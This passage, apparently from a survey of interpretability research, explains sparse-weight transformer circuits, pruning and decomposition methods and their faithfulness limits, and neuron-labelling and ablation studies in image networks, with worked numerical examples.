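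Each training step starts with an ordinary update of all the weights. The program then keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, the matrix becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The next update also applies to the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return if its new weight is large enough. The fraction of weights kept starts at 100% and usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

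A neuron that can read from only a few channels (individual numbers) of the residual stream can't easily spread one concept across many of them. This is meant to reduce superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Gao and colleagues also limit the activations, keeping about a quarter of them nonzero at each point. One part of the model stays dense, a table that gives every possible next token a fixed score based on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs.

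This does not make the training procedure transparent in Lipton's third sense. Gao and colleagues found a bug that made some weights go abruptly from dense to sparse in the middle of training. They kept it because fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability.

### Cutting out a circuit

Even a very sparse model is too big to read as a whole, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list.

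A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest circuit containing a neuron has three nodes (a read, the neuron and a write) and two edges.

Finding a circuit means deciding which nodes to keep, a process that the paper calls pruning. Each node i gets a mask mᵢ, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The node's activation aᵢ then becomes

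aᵢ′ = mᵢaᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)āᵢ

where āᵢ is its average activation over the training text, so deleting a node means ablating it to its average. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the masks to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

A larger λ favours a smaller circuit. Because a mask jumps between 0 and 1, it has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right token. The same masks apply to every prompt in the task and every position in the text.

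### Closing a string and counting brackets

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, activating positively on both single and double marks. A second neuron classifies the mark, activating positively on a double mark and negatively on a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector's output to select the token to attend to and the classifier's output as the information to copy from it.

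An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query, from the current token, by a key, from the earlier one. It turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 5, and two other tokens in the string have keys of 0. The opening mark's weight is then e⁵/(e⁵ + 2), or about 0.99. If the classifier gives +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.99 or −0.99, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

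This circuit meets Lipton's first two conditions very well, because a person can do the whole calculation on paper and every part has a plain meaning. It is also fairly well separated from the rest of the network. Its two neurons and its attention channels have only 41 connections in total, 9 of which the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues found that some of its nodes, though not all, keep the same meaning throughout the training text. In the example they chose to show, a node is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero everywhere else.

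The bracket counter works by averaging. One attention head gives equal weight to every token so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head compares this average with a threshold and makes the model output two closing brackets if it is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list gives 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list gives 2/10 = 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But after 40 tokens the nested list gives only 2/40 = 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with a single bracket. We would also expect an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment to make the model close the ten-token flat list with two brackets, because it raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2.

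Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full, unpruned model. This is much better evidence for the circuit description than a low task loss, because the mistakes were predicted from the description and occurred on inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

However, to get this tidy description, the researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. They warn that this step can hide superposition if applied too freely. The six channels in the description have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the 48 neurons and 11 attention channels it omits have another 1,217.

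A third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. When the code first assigns the variable, one attention head copies its name onto the token for its value. When the name appears again, another head uses the name to find that token and retrieve the type. Here the researchers say only that they believe the model works this way. They picked all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

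### What sparsity gains and costs

To see whether sparse training helps in general, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predict Python about equally well. They pruned both models for each task and counted the remaining edges. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. When they instead deleted the circuit and left everything else in place, performance on the task collapsed. By the earlier ablation definitions, the circuits are both sufficient and necessary.

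When the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser by setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, but the researchers have not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the H100, a common AI processor, the special units perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to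 narrow the efficiency gap but never close it, so this kind of training is unlikely to produce a leading model.

An alternative that takes less compute is to train a dense model and delete most of its weights afterwards. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tries this with vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, and finds that it doesn't simplify the computation. At every setting of the pressure towards small circuits, the pruned models' circuits contain a larger share of the nodes than the dense model's circuits do. At 90% sparsity the models lose almost all their accuracy, and their circuits are still larger. Sparsity seems to help when it is imposed during training.

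Gao and colleagues instead try to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back before each layer. The training loss penalizes inaccurate translations. It also penalizes departures from the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

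In one test, the researchers gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-quote value and sent the change across the bridge. The probability that the dense model gave to a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel for lines of code that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. As with the patches discussed earlier, the changes may have worked through a route that the dense model doesn't normally use.

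### Circuits that the full network doesn't use

Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are completely faithful. Their ideal is a strict test called causal scrubbing, which the circuits don't fully pass. It requires that any deleted node can be set to any value it takes on ordinary text, not only its average, without harming the result. It also requires that two activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. In early attempts, meeting even the first requirement proved much harder than pruning with averages. Gao and colleagues argue that averaging is more likely to make a circuit look worse than better.

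A 2026 replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program gives reason to doubt this kind of pruning. It used models trained on simple English stories and three tasks of its own: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

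The replication then applied the same pruning to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model would have learned this rule from stories. Pruning still produced a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, although it took about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task. A method that only revealed existing mechanisms should not have found a circuit for the nonsense task.

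Pruning can do this because choosing which nodes to delete is a powerful way to program a network. With thousands of nodes to choose from, the optimiser can find a set to keep whose outputs happen to add up to the desired output. A rescaling step near the end of the network makes this easier. Suppose that many nodes each push slightly towards the right word and pruning keeps three of them. The activations are now smaller overall, so the rescaling magnifies them, and three nodes can have the effect of many. When the replication froze the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger but not reliably more faithful, since they generalised better in one model and worse in another.

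In some circuits, the pruned model worked differently from the original. One attention head in the original model drew mainly on the name to choose a pronoun. Pruning removed everything that directed this head's attention, so it drew equally on every word. The circuit still worked because the only signals left for the head to copy were strong on names and weak elsewhere. Anyone reading the pruned circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to focus on the name, although the original model does focus on it.

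Pruning also changed the meaning of individual nodes. One had positive activations on male names before pruning but negative activations on female names after it. Another separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model would have been wrong for the original.

The last experiment tested how the circuits behave on new inputs. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged…", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. The training examples for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people are the same sex. The full model was right 89% of the time on mixed pairs and 81% on same-sex pairs, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Pruning ran 100 times from different random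 starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got same-sex pairs almost entirely wrong.

These results count against the pruning more than against sparse training, and the replication's author agrees. The author set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they would have added around 100 nodes to the circuit for the simple pronoun task. The results still show that a small, readable circuit with a low task loss may not be the mechanism that the network uses. They don't show that the string-closing circuit is wrong, and the bracket counter passed the sort of test on new inputs that many of the replication's circuits failed.

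### Deleting parts in every combination

Pruning deletes all the rejected nodes at once, and errors can hide in that single test. Take an output made of three parts:

f = c + a − b, with c = 1, a = 3 and b = 3

The full output is 1. If we delete a and b together, it is still 1, so c looks like the whole circuit. But if we delete only b, the output becomes 4, and if we delete only a, it becomes −2. Each part has a large effect, but deleting both at once hides this because the effects cancel. To fix this, we require that the output stay the same when we delete any combination of the rejected parts.

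Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build a method around this requirement. It is a form of parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into simple parts. They write each weight matrix as a sum

W ≈ Σ UV′

in which every part consists of two vectors. For an input x, a part multiplies the vector U by the single number V·x, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then varies the strength of every part between its importance and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 may be fully present, fully absent or anything between. Under all these variations, the output is supposed to stay nearly the same.

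Nobody can try every combination, so the method picks some strengths at random and finds others by adversarial search, in which an optimiser looks for the strengths that damage the output most. Requiring this robustness also rules out a lookup table that has a separate part for each training text and marks only that part as important for that text. Such a table could reproduce every output, but when some of the other parts are switched on as well, they interfere and the output goes wrong.

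The researchers applied this to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 active parts, an average of 205 of which matter for any one token. They then looked for the parts that lead the model to continue "The princess lost" with "her", to which the full model gives a probability of 0.586. Pruning with an adversary left 150 parts, while pruning without one left a neat circuit of six parts in two pathways. One pathway carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other encodes that a pronoun often follows "lost".

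| Probability of "her" | 6-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All other parts deleted | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Other parts at random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Other parts at the most damaging strengths found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit does better than the full model, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. It also survives random deletion, so random sampling alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. A 14-part circuit pruned with random deletions failed under the adversarial search in the same way. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six-part circuit probably fails because its parts are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress the pathways that promote other words.

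The small circuit still has value. Its parts are almost exactly the strongest contributors in the two main pathways of the large one, and they also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the claim that the other parts don't matter is false. A more faithful account of how the model predicts one pronoun is 25 times as long, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all of it. Their model was dense, so we don't know how much a sparse model's circuits would grow under the same test. They suspect that the problem affects a large share of the research that finds circuits by masking.

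It is hard to decide how thoroughly the adversary should search. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the decomposed model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original's (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, equal to 0 when they are identical). After 320 steps, it was 40.2. Some of this divergence reflects real faults in the decomposition, but a strong enough search can also exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter, which would lead to the rejection of a circuit that most people would call correct. Bushnaq and colleagues have no full answer, but they suggest asking for robustness to the deletions that someone studying or editing the model would realistically make.

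The decomposition also loses a considerable part of the model's ability, although it is meant to contain everything that matters. With only the important parts active, it predicts text about as well as the original model did after roughly a tenth of its training.

If the wiring is readable, a person should be able to change it by hand and get the intended result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a part that is active when the model is about to complete an emoticon such as ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would put an "o" after the colon. The edit worked but had some side effects elsewhere. Retraining the same matrix conventionally on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this example because it involved few parts, so the result does not show that such edits are easy in general.

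### One weight at a time

Circuits explain a network one task at a time, and a weight that does one thing in the string-closing task might do something else in other code. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore ask whether a single weight has one description that holds across all the text a model was trained on. That would be decomposability in nearly the literal sense Lipton gave it. They describe when a weight matters, but not what it does.

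The researchers set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text and record where its predictions change most. A language model receives those passages and writes up to 100 short rules as Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To score a rule, the researchers keep the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't, and measure the model's loss each time. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies gives 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only elsewhere gives 2.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of the first figure and one minus the second, here 0.9, and a weight passes at 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens doesn't count, since it could pass just by being broad.

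Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The percentages below are shares of the nonzero weights they sampled. The last column uses the strictest test, which a weight meets only if its average score over ten fresh samples of text passes reliably.

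| Model | Same text as the rule came from | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative, because they share a design and a training text. The sparse model's rate is less than twice the dense model's on the first test, but more than six times as high on the strictest. The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for one fresh sample. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models always ranked in the same order.

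On the strictest test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conclusion that the great majority of the parameters can be explained holds only if one counts the zeros, which need no explanation because they do nothing. About a quarter of the high-impact weights pass, a larger share than of nonzero weights overall. Some of the weights that fail may have a role that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as responding to words that refer to a person.

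The successful cases add detail that a label for a whole neuron would miss. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and according to their rules, different weights handle one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A rule's score can depend heavily on what the rule is allowed to refer to. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark on its own doesn't reveal whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the eight tokens before it, the score rose to 0.83.

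## Matching neurons and filters to objects and their parts

Most image networks are dense and not trained to be readable, but each of their filters produces a map of where in a picture it responds. Comparing this map with people's descriptions of what is at those places gives the filter a label, such as "horse" or "wheel". Most component-level explanations of image networks begin this way.

### Scoring a filter as a detector

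Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated this comparison in *Network Dissection*. They merged several collections of pictures in which people had marked what each pixel shows. The merged set, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, from scenes, objects and parts to materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The procedure for one filter has four steps:

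1. Run every picture through the network and record the filter's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept by the number that are either. Both counts run over the whole dataset.

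The last step gives the intersection over union, or IoU. Suppose a filter has 400 active pixels, the label "horse" covers 600, and 150 pixels are in both. The union is 400 + 600 − 150 = 850, so the IoU is 150/850, or about 0.18. A filter counts as a detector if its highest IoU with any concept is above 0.04, and it takes the label of that concept.

This IoU cutoff is low. In the example, a filter could get the label "horse" with only 39 shared pixels (39/961 = 0.041), even if nine-tenths of its active area were elsewhere. The cutoff is still well above chance, because active pixels make up only 0.5% of the total and would score at most about 0.005 if scattered at random. A good detector can also score poorly on a common concept. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, the active 0.5% can fill only a tenth of it, so the IoU can't exceed 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cutoff changed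 the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the counts are more useful for comparing networks than as totals.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of the method to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 filters in its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several filters often matched the same concept. The training data had no labels for objects, yet one filter learned to respond to aeroplanes, presumably because aeroplanes help identify airfields and hangars. Its IoU was only 0.09, but a simple cutoff on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy (counting both groups equally).

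### How good the labels are

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the automatic labels with human ones, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on scenes. People wrote a short description of each filter after looking at the picture patches that activated it most. Raters accepted the description for 194 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer. Of these 194 descriptions, 114 were for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials.

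For these 194 filters, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. The gap was wider in the first layer, where they accepted 37% and 82%. A filter can't get a good label if Broden has no word for what it detects, and Broden has few words for the simple patterns that low layers respond to. Some disagreements are less clearly mistakes. For example, people described one filter as detecting windows, while its automatic label was "chequered".

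The raters saw only each filter's strongest responses, so their approval doesn't show that the label fits its usual responses. A further experiment suggests that a label can misdescribe what a filter responds to. When the researchers retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, 139 of the 256 filters in the last layer kept their labels. One of the others changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new labels often shared a shape, colour or texture, as these do. "White dog" may have been the closest available label for a filter that mostly responded to something white with a certain texture.

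### Rotating the axes

Labelling filters one by one assumes that single filters are the right things to label. Earlier research had found that random mixtures of neurons looked as meaningful as single neurons. If so, a filter's label would reveal nothing special about the filter.

Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by treating the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer as coordinates and rotating the axes at random. Each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. No information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation. With two filters s and t and a turn of 45 degrees, for example, the new coordinates are

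a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (t − s)/√2

and (a − b)/√2 gives back s. A network that undoes the rotation produces exactly the same outputs as before. But the rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The original axes are therefore special, at least for the concepts in Broden.

The axes of individual neurons don't seem to be special for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on rotated and unrotated activations, and the two versions reached 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also reduced the number of matched concepts considerably while accuracy stayed about the same. The number of labelled filters therefore doesn't measure how well a network works. The rotation test also doesn't rule out meaningful directions between the axes, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit broadly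 enough to include mixtures of neurons.

### Labels made of several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced single labels with logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, again scored by IoU. Suppose a filter is active on 400 pixels, and 150 of them are among the 600 pixels labelled "car". The IoU for "car" is 150/850, or 0.18. If half of the car pixels are red and the filter is active on none of those, "car AND NOT red" covers 300 pixels and still shares 150 with the filter, so the IoU rises to 150/550, or 0.27.

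There are too many formulas to try them all. *CoSy* (2024) explains that the method fixes the length in advance and uses a beam search, which starts from single concepts, keeps a few of the best-scoring formulas at each step and adds another concept to each. This can miss a good formula whose first part scores badly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) offers a search that is certain to find the best-scoring formula. Even so, a higher score is weak evidence for a longer label, because the best formula of three concepts can't score lower than the best single concept. A formula that repeats one concept three times scores the same as that concept alone.

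Mu and Andreas found that many filters in image classifiers respond to abstract but coherent concepts, while others are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones. Image classifiers performed better when the filters with clear formulas were active. In networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, neurons with clear formulas often followed crude word-matching rules, and the networks performed worse when these neurons were active. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict how an edit to the input would change the model's answer, and made "copy-paste" examples that caused the predicted errors. These successful predictions are better evidence for a formula than a high IoU, because they test it on something new.

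All of these labels describe only a filter's strongest responses. The threshold in Network Dissection excludes 99.5% of positions, although the next layer receives the activations from all of them. A filter might respond strongly to one thing and moderately to another, and both responses would affect the output. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) therefore divides a filter's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each.

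### Labels in free text

Newer methods don't need pictures with every pixel marked. This matters for vision transformers, since neurons in some of their layers give one number per picture rather than a map. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose and refine labels for such neurons without extra training. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sorts the pictures that most activate a neuron into clusters, proposes labels for each cluster using a model that scores how well words match pictures, and checks the labels. One transformer neuron that older methods labelled "dog" got more specific labels, such as "short dense coat".

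*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes many labelling methods as choosing the concept whose presence is most similar to the neuron's activation, under some similarity measure. A common measure is how well the activation classifies pictures by whether they contain the concept. The result depends heavily on which pictures are used in the test.

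*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 neurons and checked the labels on pictures from a web search. For 32 of the neurons, at least 80% of the pictures of the labelled concept activated the neuron, and for 29 of these the activations were significantly stronger than on other pictures. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of snowy mountains, but also for 53% of other pictures. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show snowy mountains, the neuron will be active for about 10 of those and about 520 of the rest. The label correctly describes what tends to activate the neuron, but anyone who took the neuron's activity to mean that a picture showed a snowy mountain would be wrong about 98% of the time.

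### Pictures made to activate a filter

Feature visualisation starts from a picture of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise one filter's activation. The final picture shows what the filter responds to most, and a person interprets it without a predefined vocabulary.

The strongest possible input may look nothing like the inputs that a filter normally receives. Consider a filter with the activation

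a = s + 10 × max(0, z − 1)

where s measures stripes and z measures some odd fine-grained pattern, and both lie between 0 and 1 in every photograph. The second term is then always zero, so on photographs the filter is a pure stripe detector. But an optimiser that can set the pixels freely might raise z to 3, which adds 20 to the activation, and the final picture would show the odd pattern instead of stripes.

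Researchers restrict the optimiser so that the pictures look more natural. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, object that these restrictions bias the pictures towards what people prefer to see, and that showing everything a filter responds to usually produces a chaotic image. Much of a picture's clarity may therefore come from the restrictions. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines how unreliable feature visualisations can be. Photographs that strongly activate the filter are a useful check, because they are at least the kind of input the network was built for.

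### Training each filter to respond to one part

Training can discourage filters from mixing several patterns, as they may in ordinary networks. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, add a loss that pushes each filter in a high layer to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. Their method doesn't require the parts to be labeled in the training images.

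The loss compares a filter's activation map, an n × n grid, with a set of templates. There is one template for each position in the grid, and it describes how the map should look if the part is there. A template centred on position μ has the values

T = τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where d is the number of steps from μ, counted horizontally and vertically, and τ is a small constant. For n = 8, the value is τ at the centre, τ/2 one step away, 0 two steps away and −τ at four steps or more. For pictures of other kinds of object, there is a template with −τ everywhere.

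To measure how well a map fits a template, the method multiplies them position by position and adds up the results. Suppose a filter has an activation of 6 on a cat's head and 5 on a paw six steps away, with zeros elsewhere. Its fit to the template centred on the head is 6τ − 5τ = τ. Without the response to the paw, the fit would be 6τ. If the filter is meant for cats, its best fit on a picture of a dog is 0, when it is inactive everywhere.

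The loss is the negative of the mutual information between the maps and the templates. Mutual information is high when a map leaves little doubt about which template it belongs to, so lowering the loss favours filters that respond to one category of object and to one place in each picture. A filter's category is the one that activates it most. As it runs, the network also multiplies each map by the template centred on the map's peak and sets negative values to zero, which erases the response to the paw.

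Zhang and colleagues modified four standard networks in this way and tested them on pictures of animals. They scored each filter by how often its active region overlapped its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2, a much stricter cutoff than 0.04. The table gives their results for six kinds of animal from the Pascal VOC Part dataset, with the ordinary network first and the modified one second. The part scores are for networks trained on one animal at a time.

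| Network | Average part score | Accuracy, one animal at a time | Accuracy, six animals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 95.40% → 93.93% | – |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 96.82% → 94.17% | 81.93% → 88.03% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 97.74% → 95.47% | 78.15% → 86.13% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 98.66% → 95.39% | 89.71% → 91.60% |

The distance between the activation map's peak and landmarks such as the head and neck also varied less. On pictures of birds, its average deviation in AlexNet fell from 0.150 to 0.070 of the picture's diagonal.

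Accuracy fell slightly when the network recognised one animal and rose when it distinguished several. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may have contributed. The researchers computed the part scores after the templates had erased responses far from the peak, so some of the improvement in those scores could come from the erasing rather than from what the filters learned.

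*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later version of the design, assumes each picture contains a single target object. Each filter belongs to one category, so a cat's leg and a dog's leg need separate filters, and the method has no filters for textures. Zhang and colleagues left shared parts and textures to future work.

Their group's explanatory graph separates the part patterns mixed within a filter of an already trained network. Each node stands for one pattern, so a filter that responds to both heads and paws would get a node for each. The network and its accuracy don't change, but the filter itself is still mixed, and the next layer still receives one activation map for both patterns.

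The additive model of Chen and colleagues also does not change the trained network. A second network takes the same picture and divides the first network's score into contributions from given concepts, for example 5 from the head and 2 from the wing. It is trained to make the contributions add up to the score, but many divisions give the same total. Relevance methods had the same problem, because conservation also fixes only the total. With this training alone, the second network tended to rely on a few concepts and ignore the rest, so Chen and colleagues guided its early training with rough estimates of each concept's weight.

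### Removing one filter

A labelled filter may still have no effect on the output, like neuron u in the earlier patching example. Ablation can test this, but two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from using it.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit is for one class of picture:

selectivity = (m − r)/(m + r)

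A unit's selectivity is (m − r)/(m + r), where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less damage than removing unselective ones, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units, or through pictures made to activate them, may be misleading.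 Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also found that class-selective units weren't critical to how well a network generalises.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but looked at each class separately. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a filter that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing a filter for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Such losses barely affect overall accuracy, because a fall of 50 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.14 points.

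Removing a single filter from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% for more than half of the filters. Any ablation will look somewhat damaging when judged by the worst affected of 365 classes, so a control is important. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer, and this did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing filters did. Removing selective filters damaged the worst-affected class more than removing unselective ones, although selectivity was a poor guide to the overall loss of accuracy.

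The measurements therefore agree, and the dispute is about their implications. The results for single classes undermine the suggestion that selective filters don't matter. But they don't contradict the finding that units with no clear preference matter just as much to overall performance, so a catalogue of well-labelled filters omits much of what the network relies on. The groups also studied different properties. A bed filter helps with bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it needn't be very selective for any one class. Morcos and colleagues noted that they hadn't measured selectivity for features such as beds. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which Zhou and colleagues found reduces the class information in each filter.

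### Removing and keeping groups of filters

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested groups of filters in VGG-16. They ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt recognition of ski resorts in the training pictures. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes in new pictures, weighting the two categories equally so that guessing scores 50%.

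| Filters removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

By the earlier definitions, the 20 filters are close to both necessary and sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. The pattern held across classes. Removing a class's top 20 filters reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%. Bau and colleagues concluded that the object detectors aren't spurious and that the network splits scene recognition into simpler detection problems.

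The ablations show that these filters matter, but not that they matter because of what their labels name, since the researchers chose the filters by how much damage removing them did and read the labels afterwards. However, filters that were important to many classes also tended to match their concepts more closely. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a filter's concept scores, which class its removal would hurt most. On networks it hadn't seen, it was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. Concept labels therefore carry information about what a filter is for, but the prediction was wrong for most filters.

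### Switching filters on

Under Harding's conditions for representation, described earlier, activating a detector where its concept is absent should make the network act as if the concept were present. Adversarial attacks, which alter a network's answer through changes to a picture that are too small to see, come close to this test. When Bau and colleagues made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, its detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while detectors for beds, heads and sofas became active where there were no such objects. The attack also changed activity in the rest of the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the detectors.

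A generator, a network that produces pictures from random numbers, allows a cleaner test because its filters act before the picture exists, so they can't be detecting anything in it. Bau and colleagues took a generator trained on photographs of churches and labelled its filters by comparing their maps with the pictures it produced. Removing the 20 filters that best matched trees cut the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other filters must also help to draw trees.

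Forcing 20 door filters to a high activation at a place on a building added a door whose size and style suited the building. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree almost never added one. "Door" is a good label for what these filters contribute on a wall, but whether a door appears also depends on the surrounding activations.

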